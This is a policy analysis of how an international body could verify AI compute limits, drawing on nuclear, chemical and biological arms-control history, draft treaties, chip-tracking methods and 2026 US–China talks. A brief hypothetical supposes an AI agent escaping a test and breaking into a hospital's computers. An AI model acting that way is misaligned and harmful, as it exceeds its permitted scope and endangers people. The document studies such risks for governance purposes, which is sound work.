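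Inspectors got much better at detecting violations after the Iraq case, partly because members gave them new powers and partly because some members shared intelligence. The response to violations did not improve in the same way. It was strongest when no permanent member of the UN Security Council wanted to protect the accused state, as with Iraq in 1991 and Iran from 2006 to 2010. The veto matters even more for compute, because the United States and China both have one.

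These are the cases that went wrong, so they can't show how often inspection works. In 2025 the agency drew conclusions about 179 states, and the great majority of its visits caused no dispute. Most of those states probably wouldn't have built a bomb anyway, which is the selection effect again. But inspection may also have reassured neighbours who would otherwise have started their own programmes, and such successes leave no incident to study.

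### Syria's chemical weapons

The OPCW's greatest success began with a threat of force. In August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus, and the United States prepared to bomb Syria. Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons to avoid the strikes. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention within weeks and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country must destroy its own weapons and may not transfer them to anyone. These rules did not suit Syria, which was at war, so the Security Council authorised other governments to take the chemicals away. Danish and Norwegian ships carried them from the port of Latakia, and an American ship neutralised about 600 tonnes in the Mediterranean. Plants in Finland, Germany, Britain and the United States dealt with most of the rest. The last declared chemicals left Syria in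 June 2014. Most of this help was voluntary, and it came because, for a few months, Washington and Moscow wanted the same result.

Syria had not declared everything. In April 2017 another sarin attack killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. A joint UN and OPCW team blamed the Syrian government, and Russia then vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate.

Britain responded by taking the question of blame to the OPCW, where no member has a veto. At a special meeting in June 2018, members voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW's own staff name those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The rules required two-thirds of those voting, and the motion got 77 per cent. The staff first blamed the Syrian air force in April 2020, for three attacks in 2017. A year later, members suspended Syria's voting rights.

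That vote is good evidence that voting rules matter, since the same governments held the same opinions in both bodies and only the Security Council let one of them block the investigation. It is also evidence that a better rule has limits, since the OPCW could now identify an attacker and take away its vote, but stricter penalties still needed the Council, where, as Wasil notes, Russia protected Syria.

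### The inspection nobody has requested

In the OPCW's almost thirty years, no member has ever requested a challenge inspection, even though governments have had reason to. Britain accused Russia of using a nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018, and the United States accused Russian forces in 2024 of using chemical weapons in Ukraine. In the Salisbury case, Britain asked OPCW experts to confirm what the poison was, which they could do in Britain.

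Requesting an inspection carries several risks for a country. It has to name a particular place, which can expose a source. The rules allow up to 108 hours between the inspectors' arrival in the country and their entry to the site, so the accused may have emptied the building by then. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused can claim to be innocent. The accused can also request an inspection in return, and few governments want foreigners at their defence laboratories. The IMF's "supplemental consultations" fell out of use for a similar reason, because everyone took them as accusations.

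Supporters of the power can say that nobody has needed it because it has deterred cheating. Critics say that it is not a real option, and that every government knows this. Both accounts fit the absence of requests, so judging between them depends on how often a member had good grounds for one. Suppose that each credible accusation would have a 50 per cent chance of leading to a request if the power were a real option, and a 2 per cent chance if it were not. One accusation without a request would then favour the critics' account by about 2 to 1 (0.98 / 0.5), and four would favour it by about 15 to 1 (0.98⁴ / 0.5⁴).

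That calculation wrongly treats the accusations as independent. The best-known ones concern Russia and Syria, which Russia protected. The power could be useless against a permanent member of the Security Council and the countries it protects, but still worry a country with no such protector.

Libya provides a small test of whether the risk of a challenge inspection deters members from hiding weapons. Muammar Gaddafi's government joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2004 and declared its mustard gas, but hid several hundred filled munitions, which the government that overthrew it declared in 2011. The risk of an inspection was evidently not enough to make Gaddafi give them up, at a time when Libya was trying to improve relations with the West.

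The IAEA's special inspection is slightly more likely to be useful even when it isn't invoked, because governments often accept a visit that isn't called a special inspection. Iran, for example, kept inspectors out of two suspected sites for months in 2020, but let them in by September after the Board passed a resolution in June. It is hard to know whether the possibility of a special inspection influenced Iran, because it also wanted to avoid a referral.

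Better evidence would come from the files of governments that cheated. If Syrian officials under President Assad moved or destroyed chemicals because they feared a challenge inspection, their papers might show it, and the government that replaced Assad's in December 2024 has less reason to hide them. Another sign would be a suspected country opening a site after another government privately threatened to request an inspection. The critics would have a stronger case if records showed that officials with strong evidence against a weak country decided not to request an inspection because they thought it pointless.

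The public record favours the critics where a great power is involved and leaves the other cases open.

A compute charter could reduce the stigma of short-notice inspections by making them routine. If the secretariat had to carry out ten a year, most of them at randomly chosen sites, a visit would not amount to an accusation, and inspectors could include a suspected site without revealing who had tipped them off. In return, members would have to accept more intrusion in ordinary years.

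### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. In *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, Kritski and Almeida (2026) credit the treaty to pressure from governments, scientists and public health organisations. It has no inspectorate. Members exchange voluntary reports, and a handful of staff in Geneva support their meetings. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the Security Council.

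The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed infected meat. American officials doubted this but had no right to send anyone to look, and the Soviet Union would have vetoed a complaint to the UN Security Council. Outside scientists did not reach the city until 1992. They showed that the victims had been downwind of the plant.

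Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent much of the 1990s negotiating an inspection system. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would fail to catch cheats but might expose commercial and defence secrets. AI companies could raise the same objection to inspections of their data centres.

North Korea's false declaration came to light within about a year of the first inspections, while the truth about Sverdlovsk took thirteen years to emerge. This comparison somewhat overstates the value of inspections, because plutonium leaves a measurable trace and needs large plants, while a laboratory that grows anthrax can look much like one that makes vaccines. Inspectors with full access might have missed the Soviet programme, as they missed Iraq's, but they would at least have had the right to ask about the Sverdlovsk plant.

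### Lessons for an "IAEA for AI"

Wasil concludes that inspectorates are worth having because they give governments information they trust, but that they cannot replace "national buy-in". He also thinks nobody should expect compliance to stay constant. In his view, this matters less for AI than it might seem, because an agreement would only have to hold until researchers, perhaps in a joint international laboratory, learned to build advanced AI safely. He imagines this taking 10, 30 or 50 years.

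Even the shortest of these periods is longer than either nuclear deal lasted. North Korea's freeze held for about eight years, and Iran kept to the main limits of its deal for about three and a half years. But each deal was with one hostile country, and the wider NPT has lasted more than half a century.

In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, written during the bombing of Iran, Brundage argues that a body of this kind may be necessary but would not be enough. It would need access to data centres and a reputation for sticking to the facts. He notes that the IAEA arguably had the equivalent of both, and war came anyway. He is more hopeful about the monitoring itself, since chip production depends on so few companies, and thinks most governments could agree on minimum rules against dangers they all want to avoid, such as AI that helps people make biological weapons.

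Since then, Iran has accused Grossi of passing information to its enemies, and Iran, Russia and China have all called the referral political, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The three countries objected to what the Board did with the findings. An inspectorate's reputation can suffer from its members' votes as well as from its own mistakes.

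Brundage also describes a "last mile" problem. Inspectors could measure how much uranium Iran had enriched, but the United States and Israel still disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a bomb. Similarly, tracking the world's ten largest data centres might be quite easy, and tracking the top thousand very hard. It would be harder still to learn that a company had switched off a safety feature because it slowed research.

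Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who led the OPCW from 2010 to 2018, are more encouraging. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), they argue that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Üzümcü was in charge when ships removed Syria's declared chemicals and when sarin killed people in Khan Shaykhun three years later. The precedents support their claim if governing a risk means reducing it, but are much less reassuring if one undetected breach would be a disaster.

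The biggest difference with AI may be how little time governments would have to react. The 2015 deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb, so that other governments could respond to a breach. Brundage thinks the equivalent period for AI could be months, but might be hours or less for some important changes. Even with months, a body that worked at the IAEA's pace would struggle. Fifteen months passed between the Board's finding against Iran and its referral, and in that time the hidden cluster described earlier could have completed seven training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP.

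## Draft AI charters: which steps technology can take over and which stay with members

Some draft AI charters would use technology in the hope of making a monitoring body faster than the nuclear inspectorate and less dependent on its members. Chips could report their location, sensors could check what a data centre is computing, and hardware could halt a forbidden training run before any board met. Two drafts are detailed enough to test this hope. One is a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would ban the largest training runs. The other would gradually build an agency out of national regulators, probably without China.

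### A treaty run by Washington and Beijing

The stricter draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that expects superintelligent AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete treaty of fifteen articles, with four main limits.

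| Limit | What happens above it |
|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP in one training run | The developer reports the run in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve it in writing |
| 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |
| 10²⁴ FLOP in one training run | Banned |
| 16 H100-equivalents in one place or network | The owner keeps the chips in a declared, monitored facility |

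These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the treaty would forbid anyone to train it again. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 at the time, would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

Scher and colleagues wanted a margin because better algorithms have been cutting the computation needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP now would need about 1.2 × 10²² in four years. The treaty therefore also restricts research into better training methods and more efficient chips.

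An Executive Council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its only members at first. The Council could act only by consensus. A secretariat called the Coalition Technical Body would track chips, coordinate inspections and update the technical rules, but either Council member could veto its decisions. In an emergency, the secretariat's director-general could change a threshold for 30 days without asking the Council.

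Members would have 120 days to register their clusters and would update the list every 90 days. Inspectors would initially have continuous access to the declared sites. If the technical body could not tell whether chips were doing forbidden work, the owner would have to switch them off, even without proof of a breach. But the veto seems to cover this decision too, which would let either Council member keep its own chips running.

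A country accused of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Council could then order more monitoring, make the country give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which range from cyberattacks to military strikes on data centres. A member with credible evidence could also take such action alone, as a last resort, and the others would promise not to retaliate.

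### An agency that grows out of national rules

By 2024, several governments had begun to test or regulate models trained with around 10²⁶ FLOP. Belfield proposes to build on this work with an International AI Agency, which would turn their rules into common standards, check that developers followed them and help spread the benefits of AI. The agency would monitor companies and data centres directly, whereas the certification scheme described earlier would judge governments. Belfield regards this difference as one of degree.

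The agency would take on its role in five phases. National AI safety institutes would test new models, then pool their methods, and governments would agree on standards at AI summits. Monitoring would begin with simple checks, such as whether companies had published the safety policies they promised. Inspections of data centres would come last. Belfield wants them limited to the largest clusters, where inspectors might check randomly chosen racks for tampering with the monitoring equipment. He notes that the IAEA took about thirteen years from its founding to agree on its own model for inspections.

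Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would penalize any country that failed the agency's standards by refusing to export large numbers of advanced chips to it. Chips go out of date within a few years, so a country could not rely on a stockpile for long. Belfield expects China to stay outside because of its rivalry with the United States, its objections to existing chip controls and allied fears of espionage. He gives no voting rules, so it is unclear who would declare a country non-compliant and whether its allies could block the decision.

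### How to check what chips are doing

Verifiers have to establish both whether declared chips are doing what their owner claims and whether anyone has undeclared chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats these as separate questions.

Chip tracking mainly addresses undeclared chips. Companies would report each sale or transfer to a registry like the one Trager proposes. Belfield thinks a registry could start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Koopmanschap and Barten expect tracking to keep new chips out of hidden sites, even if the threshold falls, because so few factories make the chips.

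Chips already in use are much harder to account for. Epoch AI traced most of them to an owner, but Koopmanschap and Barten report that it matched only 15 per cent to specific buildings. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that smugglers had probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, enough for two to twenty clusters like the hidden one described earlier.

A chip can also help to prove its location. A server sends it a coded question, and the chip signs the answer with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the question and reply take 4 milliseconds in total, the chip must be less than 600 kilometres away. A slow reply proves little, because the network may be congested. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), nobody yet uses this check to enforce export controls,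 but existing technology would allow it. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that an owner who extracted the key could make a chip appear to be somewhere else.

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can try to account for the work done on them. One possible way is for the chips to keep tamper-resistant records of what they run, which could eventually be the most accurate method. But the security features of current chips may not withstand a state's hackers, and some chips might need replacing. The owner also has to trust that the manufacturer has not built in a back door.

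A strict limit on computation needs much more exact accounting than a loose one, because small gaps add up. Suppose a declared data centre runs 10,000 H100-equivalents for a month at 40 per cent of their top speed, which comes to about 10²⁵ operations. If inspectors can explain 95 per cent of them, about 5 × 10²³ remain unexplained each month. The unexplained total would exceed MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ after two months, but would take about sixteen years to reach a looser limit of 10²⁶.

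Inspectors can test an owner's account of a training run by repeating parts of it. Suppose the record has 1,000 segments and the owner has falsified 20 of them. If inspectors rerun 100 segments chosen at random, they have about an 88 per cent chance of picking at least one of the false ones. They would need a computing cluster that both sides trusted not to leak the developer's code and data, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

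Sensors outside the chips can measure power use or copy the data passing between them. Power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy work such as climate simulation, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The more recent *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses finer measurements, recording the electric current supplied to an Nvidia H200 during training, ordinary use and non-AI work. Some of the training was hidden inside work declared as ordinary use, which is a realistic form of cheating. But a test on one chip does not show that the method would work in a data centre whose owner is trying to fool thousands of sensors.

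It matters who builds the network sensors, because a cluster's owner may fear spying and the inspectors may fear sabotage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record a cluster's traffic without a processor that both sides trust. The method provides evidence only about known clusters, and the paper places undeclared ones outside its scope.

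Whistleblowing needs no new technology, but its value depends heavily on how loyal the staff are. Suppose 200 people know about a secret cluster. If each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 87 per cent. If careful selection and fear reduce each person's chance to 0.1 per cent, the chance of at least one report falls to 18 per cent. The MIRI treaty would require members to protect informants and offer them asylum, which would help informants most once they had left the country.

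### What survives without political will

Scher and Thiergart think governments could probably verify many agreements on AI, even if they needed to do so very soon. But they assume "substantial political will", meaning committed support from key decision-makers, and some participation by the countries under inspection. They report that the vast majority of their methods need years of research, and suggest that physical inspections could often substitute for methods that aren't ready. The less ready the technology is, the more access governments have to grant, so a charter would require the most from its members in its first years.

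| Method | Readiness in late 2026 | Main gap | Does it need the suspected state's help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and intelligence | In use | Small or disguised sites | No |
| Tracking new chips | Possible with existing records | Older, smuggled or home-made chips | No, if the exporters do it |
| Location by response time | Possible with existing technology | Stolen keys and chips kept offline | Yes, but sellers could require it |
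| Records kept on the chip | Needs years of research | Hacking by the owner | Yes |
| Rerunning declared work | Needs trusted clusters | Work the owner never recorded | Yes |
| Power and network sensors | Experimental | Disguised work | Yes |
| Whistleblowers | Ready | Loyal or frightened staff | No, if they can get abroad |

The technical findings still hold, because what a sensor can measure does not depend on politics. But most methods for checking declared data centres require members to let the equipment in, so they are unusable if members are unwilling. The remaining methods are those that outsiders can use from a distance or impose as a condition of sale, and they are better for finding chips than for showing what the chips were used for.

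Research has concentrated on the part of the problem where states cooperate. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight detailed proposals and found that the proposals focus much more on preventing misuse of monitored chips than on finding hidden ones. Yet finding hidden chips is the first task to fail as clusters shrink, and it is the most important task if a state does not want to cooperate.

Export controls may let governments test some of the technology before a treaty exists. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* argues that governments could learn from the controls which checks work. The tests would show less about whether states are willing to be inspected, because a customer that accepts a location check to buy chips has not agreed to let a rival's inspectors into a military laboratory.

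### The conflict between assurance and secrecy

Even a willing government may have good reason to refuse inspectors. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Scientists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake using seismographs, but inspectors sent to check might also spy. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

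In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) thinks AI could make this old problem worse. He imagines the United States and China agreeing to declare every training run above a certain size. To check the declarations, each would want to know how many chips the other had, how they were connected and what they were running. The answers would also reveal how fast the other country could expand its computing, where its bottlenecks were and which sites served its armed forces.

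Governments that fear what rivals could learn from monitoring restrict access, which leaves more doubt about whether they are complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement then use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the exposure again. Better technology does not necessarily help, because a country has to consider both what a rival could infer from its data today and what a more capable AI system might infer from the same stored data in five years. Daley concludes that stronger monitoring can make agreement harder to reach.

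Part of the difficulty is that the same equipment has both civilian and military uses. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines this problem for arms control in general, and Daley uses its comparison of missile silos with biotechnology. Silos are fixed and easy to recognise, while a fermenter might produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. A large computing cluster is as visible as a silo but, like a fermenter, can be put to civilian or military use.

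Supporters of privacy-preserving verification reply that inspectors can check compliance without seeing the underlying data. A sealed computer could compare a developer's records with the rules and report only whether the run was within the limit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats this confidentiality as a basic requirement and proposes analysing data from sensors and network taps without revealing the models or code to the other side. If such systems worked, a government could provide more assurance of its compliance without disclosing more secrets.

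Daley accepts part of this reply. He wants the inspected country to be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, a property he calls "filterability". But even a series of yes-or-no reports could reveal how often a laboratory trains new models. He cites work that measured and reduced such leaks in six limited tasks, but notes that this does not show the same is possible across a whole treaty when one party is a hostile state.

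The reply is strongest for declared data centres, where the owner can prepare records and both sides can examine the equipment beforehand. It does little for a suspected hidden cluster, because someone has to enter the building, and cryptography can't stop an inspector from seeing what else is there, such as a missile-guidance laboratory. The MIRI treaty allows more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive sites. Governments probably wouldn't sign without this provision, but those are also the sites where they would be most likely to hide something.

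Daley's cycle is plausible, but no one has measured it, because no two governments have tried to negotiate such an agreement. He thinks governments could slow the cycle by testing methods together before their positions become harder to change. Scientists did this for the nuclear test ban, though it took two decades.

### The hidden cluster under both drafts

The two drafts would lead to quite different responses to the case described earlier, in which one member has concealed 50,000 H100-equivalents in what looks like a cryptocurrency mine.

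| Step | MIRI treaty | Belfield's agency | What members still have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare | The suspect should list every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | Companies report chips to a registry and large runs to regulators | Bear the cost of an honest list |
| Detect | Intelligence, sales records, power use and informants | Missing chips and random audits | Share intelligence and admit auditors |
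| Inspect | The Council must agree, then the suspect has 24 hours to grant access | No short-notice inspection of suspected sites | Vote and admit inspectors |
| Find | The Council decides whether a breach occurred | The agency judges compliance, under rules not yet written | Vote |
| Decide | The Council agrees on a response, or one member acts alone | Exporting countries stop chip sales | Vote, or risk acting alone |
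| Respond | Loss of chips, sanctions, sabotage or strikes | No new advanced chips | Bear lost sales, retaliation or war |

Under the MIRI treaty, any unregistered cluster of this size is itself a breach, so inspectors would only need to find the chips, not prove what they had been computing. Satellites are good at spotting sites this large, and Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to every place with unusually high power use, such as aluminium smelters. That would presumably include a cryptocurrency mine.

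A member that received a tip-off might hesitate to share it. MIRI's *Summary* explains that the treaty encourages members to contribute to verification but does not oblige them to. The technical body must also pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to both the United States and China. If Japan's intelligence service reported a hidden Chinese cluster, China would learn what Japan knew, and perhaps how it knew. The treaty requires precautions to protect secrets and informants, but it is hard to see how they would work in this case.

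The vote on an inspection is a more serious obstacle, because it needs consensus on the Council and the draft doesn't require a suspected member to stand aside. If the hidden cluster were in China or the United States, that government could block the inspection, the finding and any collective penalty. Under the chemical weapons treaty, which Scher and colleagues used as their model, an inspection goes ahead unless members vote to stop it. The draft also gives members control of the finding, the one step the secretariat controlled in the general scheme set out earlier.

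The cluster could also complete a banned run before its owner had to acknowledge a complaint, even though the treaty's deadlines are very short by diplomatic standards. Under the assumptions used earlier, the cluster could perform 10²² FLOP in about eight minutes and 10²⁴ in about fourteen hours. The best chance to stop such a run would be while builders were still installing the cluster's power lines and cooling.

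The treaty looks stronger against a third country than against the United States or China. If neither of them wanted to protect the suspected country, they could approve an inspection within hours and cut off its chip supply. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to rely on their own intelligence about each other and, ultimately, on their own means of response. The treaty would still help by putting inspectors in declared sites, which would make it harder to divert chips from them.

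Under Belfield's scheme, detection would depend largely on where the chips came from. Suppose a suspected country has registered 5 million chips and secretly moved 50,000 of them. If an auditor asks to see 100 registered chips at random, the chance that at least one is missing is 63 per cent. With 300 chips, it is 95 per cent. A few hundred checks would therefore very likely expose the diversion, provided that the country lets the auditors in. They would not detect chips that were never registered, whether smuggled in or made domestically.

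The penalty would also take effect slowly, because the 50,000 chips would keep working after exports stopped, long enough to finish a large training run. A country such as the United Arab Emirates, which imports its advanced chips, would have a strong reason to avoid losing future supplies. China, which export controls already deny the best chips, and the United States, whose own companies design them, would have much less to lose.

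### How far better detection can replace willingness

In the deterrence model, these technologies mainly raise p, the chance of detection. Members deter a breach only if q, the chance that they act on a detection, exceeds G / (p × L), where G is the gain from cheating and L is the penalty. With the earlier figures (G = 20 and L = 100), q must exceed 0.2 / p, so the minimum q falls as detection improves.

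| Chance of detection (p) | Chance of action needed (q) |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | More than 0.67 |
| 0.6 | More than 0.33 |
| 0.9 | More than 0.22 |
| 1.0 | More than 0.20 |

Good technology can therefore make up for much of members' unwillingness to act, but not all of it. If members would act on half of the detections, raising the probability of detection, p, from 0.3 to 0.6 would be enough to deter the state. Even perfect detection would not deter it if they would act on only a tenth. Moving from 90 per cent detection to certainty lowers the share of detections that members must act on by only about two percentage points.

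These figures assume that detection comes in time. Daley points out that discovering a run after the developer has trained and copied the model gives other countries information, but too late to serve as a warning. If they were equally likely to discover the hidden cluster on any of its first 200 days of operation, they would have about a 30 per cent chance of doing so before a two-month run ended. Continuous monitoring would help with declared chips but not with a hidden cluster, which would have no monitors.

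MIRI's treaty is meant to raise the chance of action, q, by letting members act alone. Suppose three countries each have an independent 20 per cent chance of responding. The chance of action would be below 1 per cent if all three had to agree, but 49 per cent if any one of them could act. Those chances would be far lower against the United States or China, because bombing a data centre in either country could start a nuclear war. The rule could also be abused. The Council reviews each action afterwards, but a Council member that had attacked without good reason could presumably block criticism of itself.

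### Hardware that works without a vote

The main exception to this pattern is hardware that restricts a chip automatically. One version needs a new digital licence every few weeks and slows down or stops without it. Belfield describes chips that would not start a large training run until several parties had approved it. Scher and colleagues mention "killswitches" that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters, but left these out of the treaty's text.

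In the deterrence model, such a lock raises q as the six-month export licences described earlier do, but it would also disable chips a country already had. The threat could be very strong for a country that depended on imported chips.

For chips made within the American alliance, a few companies and the governments that regulate them would first have to agree to install the locks. China would not have to agree to anything beyond buying the chips. Chinese manufacturers would add locks to their own chips only if Beijing told them to, and Beijing would have little reason to do so unless American chips had locks that it could also control. Washington would then have to give a rival some power over American data centres.

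The technology is not ready. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop controls that can withstand a state's attempts to break them, though weaker versions could be ready in months. They think owners could retrofit existing chips in one to two years if the chips were already being tracked. But an owner who wanted to cheat would keep some chips out of the retrofit.

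Existing chips would take a long time to wear out. If every new chip had a lock from now on, and a quarter of the remaining unlocked chips went out of use each year, nearly 5 million of the roughly 20 million existing chips would still be in use after five years. That is almost a hundred times as many as the hidden cluster needs.

Engineers would also have to keep fixing security flaws in the locks, but owners can refuse software updates. Someone would have to hold the keys and issue the licences, which again raises the question of who votes.

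Suppose five governments hold keys, including the suspect, which can count on its own approval and one ally's. Each of the other three has a 60 per cent chance of refusing to renew the licence. If the chips need three approvals, all three of these governments must refuse to stop them, which has a 22 per cent chance of happening. If the chips need all five approvals, one refusal is enough, and the chance rises to 94 per cent. But then any of the five could shut down another country's hospitals and banks during a trade dispute, so governments would be less likely to accept the system. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends requiring several parties to approve any use of such controls, which is a sensible precaution against abuse but amounts to a vote.

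Scher and Thiergart suggest a simpler restriction that needs no keys. Chips would be wired in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. Training a large model usually requires fast connections among thousands of chips, while running a finished model needs much less, so the chips could still answer users' questions but would be inefficient for large training runs. This would probably need only minor changes to existing equipment, and no government could use it to switch off a rival's economy.

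The arrangement would become less secure as developers learned to train models over slower connections. It would also allow existing models to do AI research, which Scher and colleagues did not consider an obvious danger in August 2025 but would have to reassess for the models of late 2026. Inspectors would still have to visit regularly to check that nobody had plugged in faster cables.

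## How willing the likely members are in late 2026

Both draft charters leave crucial steps to their members, above all the United States and China. The two countries' leaders have met three times since May 2026. In September they agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. In November President Trump promised "joint guardrails", but neither government has agreed to let foreigners count its chips.

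### What would count as willingness

A statement in favour of AI safety is weak evidence, because a government that would never admit inspectors can make one too. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a government would cooperate fully with a monitoring body. Suppose also that a cooperative government would call for international talks 90 per cent of the time, and an uncooperative one 70 per cent. A call for talks should then raise the observer's estimate only to about 24 per cent.

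Letting foreign experts check a data centre is much better evidence. If a cooperative government would allow this 30 per cent of the time and an uncooperative one 2 per cent, seeing it should raise the estimate to about 79 per cent. Not seeing it should lower the estimate only to about 15 per cent, since most cooperative governments wouldn't have allowed it yet either.

| Sign | What would count | What a reluctant government might do instead |
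|---|---|---|
| Admitting inspectors | Foreign experts choose a data centre and check its chips | Offer a tour of a site it has prepared |
| Sharing incident data | The government reports an accident at home before anyone else finds out | Report only what is already public |
| Paying dues | It pays in full and on time, even after an unwelcome report | Pledge money and pay late |
| Accepting an adverse finding | It stops a training run or changes a law | Dispute the method, or appeal and wait |

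Governments could admit inspectors or share incident data now, before any monitoring body exists. They can't yet pay dues to it or accept its findings, so the best evidence of whether they would is how they treat other organisations. The United States paused its payments to the WTO in 2025, and it appeals against WTO rulings to a court that can't hear the cases because it blocks the appointment of judges. China opposed the IMF's stricter rules on exchange rates, and the IMF never applied them to China's currency. But the United States also paid Brazil to settle a dispute over cotton subsidies, and China shut down illegal CFC-11 production after scientists exposed it. Both countries seem to accept unwelcome findings when doing so requires little sacrifice, but halting a leading AI company's work would require a larger one.

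### The September agreement

American and Chinese officials discussed AI on 20 September during trade talks in New York. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), has one sentence on the discussion. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, called it the two countries' first AI dialogue, although their officials had also met about AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden.

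Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that week, and both governments published what they had agreed. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which are nearly identical. The governments set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another exchange due by November, and agreed to create a channel for AI incidents. The American text refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

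Neither text gives the channel a starting date. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the governments also did not say which incidents would justify using it or what they would tell each other. When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their nuclear hotline in June 1963, they specified the route of the telegraph cable and the equipment at each end, and the hotline was working by the end of August. In a speech reported on 11 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were establishing the AI channel, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

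The missing definitions matter because governments would be much more reluctant to report some incidents than others. Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into a Chinese hospital's computers. The US government would have good reason to warn China quickly, since China might otherwise take it for an attack. If the same agent escaped inside an American military laboratory and was caught there, China would learn from a report how capable the system was and where it ran, so the US government would report the escape only if it were willing to share that information.

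It is unclear whether the dialogue took place again in November. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* said the "next exchange" probably meant the leaders' own meeting in Shenzhen that month, while CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* described a separate dialogue on AI. The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen, so they kept the promise if that meeting counts.

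The AI dialogue could be serious despite its slow start. Trump and Xi also agreed in May to create a Board of Trade, which both governments badly wanted, and it didn't meet until 13 November, by video, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. But the board has a working group on farm products and a definite task, lowering tariffs on about $30 billion of goods in each direction, while the AI dialogue has a subject but no working group or definite task.

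### What the Shenzhen meeting added

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The most interesting results are mostly in what American officials said afterwards, rather than in the documents.

| Reported result | Who announced it | Written record |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails for AI | Trump, in an interview and at a press conference | Absent from China's account |
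| Human control of major military decisions | Bessent, on television | None |
| An action plan for "strategic stability" | China | In China's account, without details |

Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The next day he told reporters at the White House that there would be joint guardrails between "the two of us", again without details (WGCU, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results*, 2026). Xi urged the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which records no agreement to do so.

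Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that AI should not launch major military operations unless a human is involved. No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The agreement goes further than the one Presidents Biden and Xi made in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons but did appear in the White House's published summary. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be very hard, because an officer could satisfy the rule on paper by approving every target within seconds of the software suggesting it.

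On the same day as his remark about minimum guardrails, Trump told the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The two positions are compatible if he wants a deal with China alone, which might not need an international body. Under the first US–Soviet treaties on strategic arms, each country used its own satellites to check the other's compliance and took complaints to a joint commission that met privately in Geneva. That worked well enough for missile silos, but satellite images cannot show what a data centre's chips are computing.

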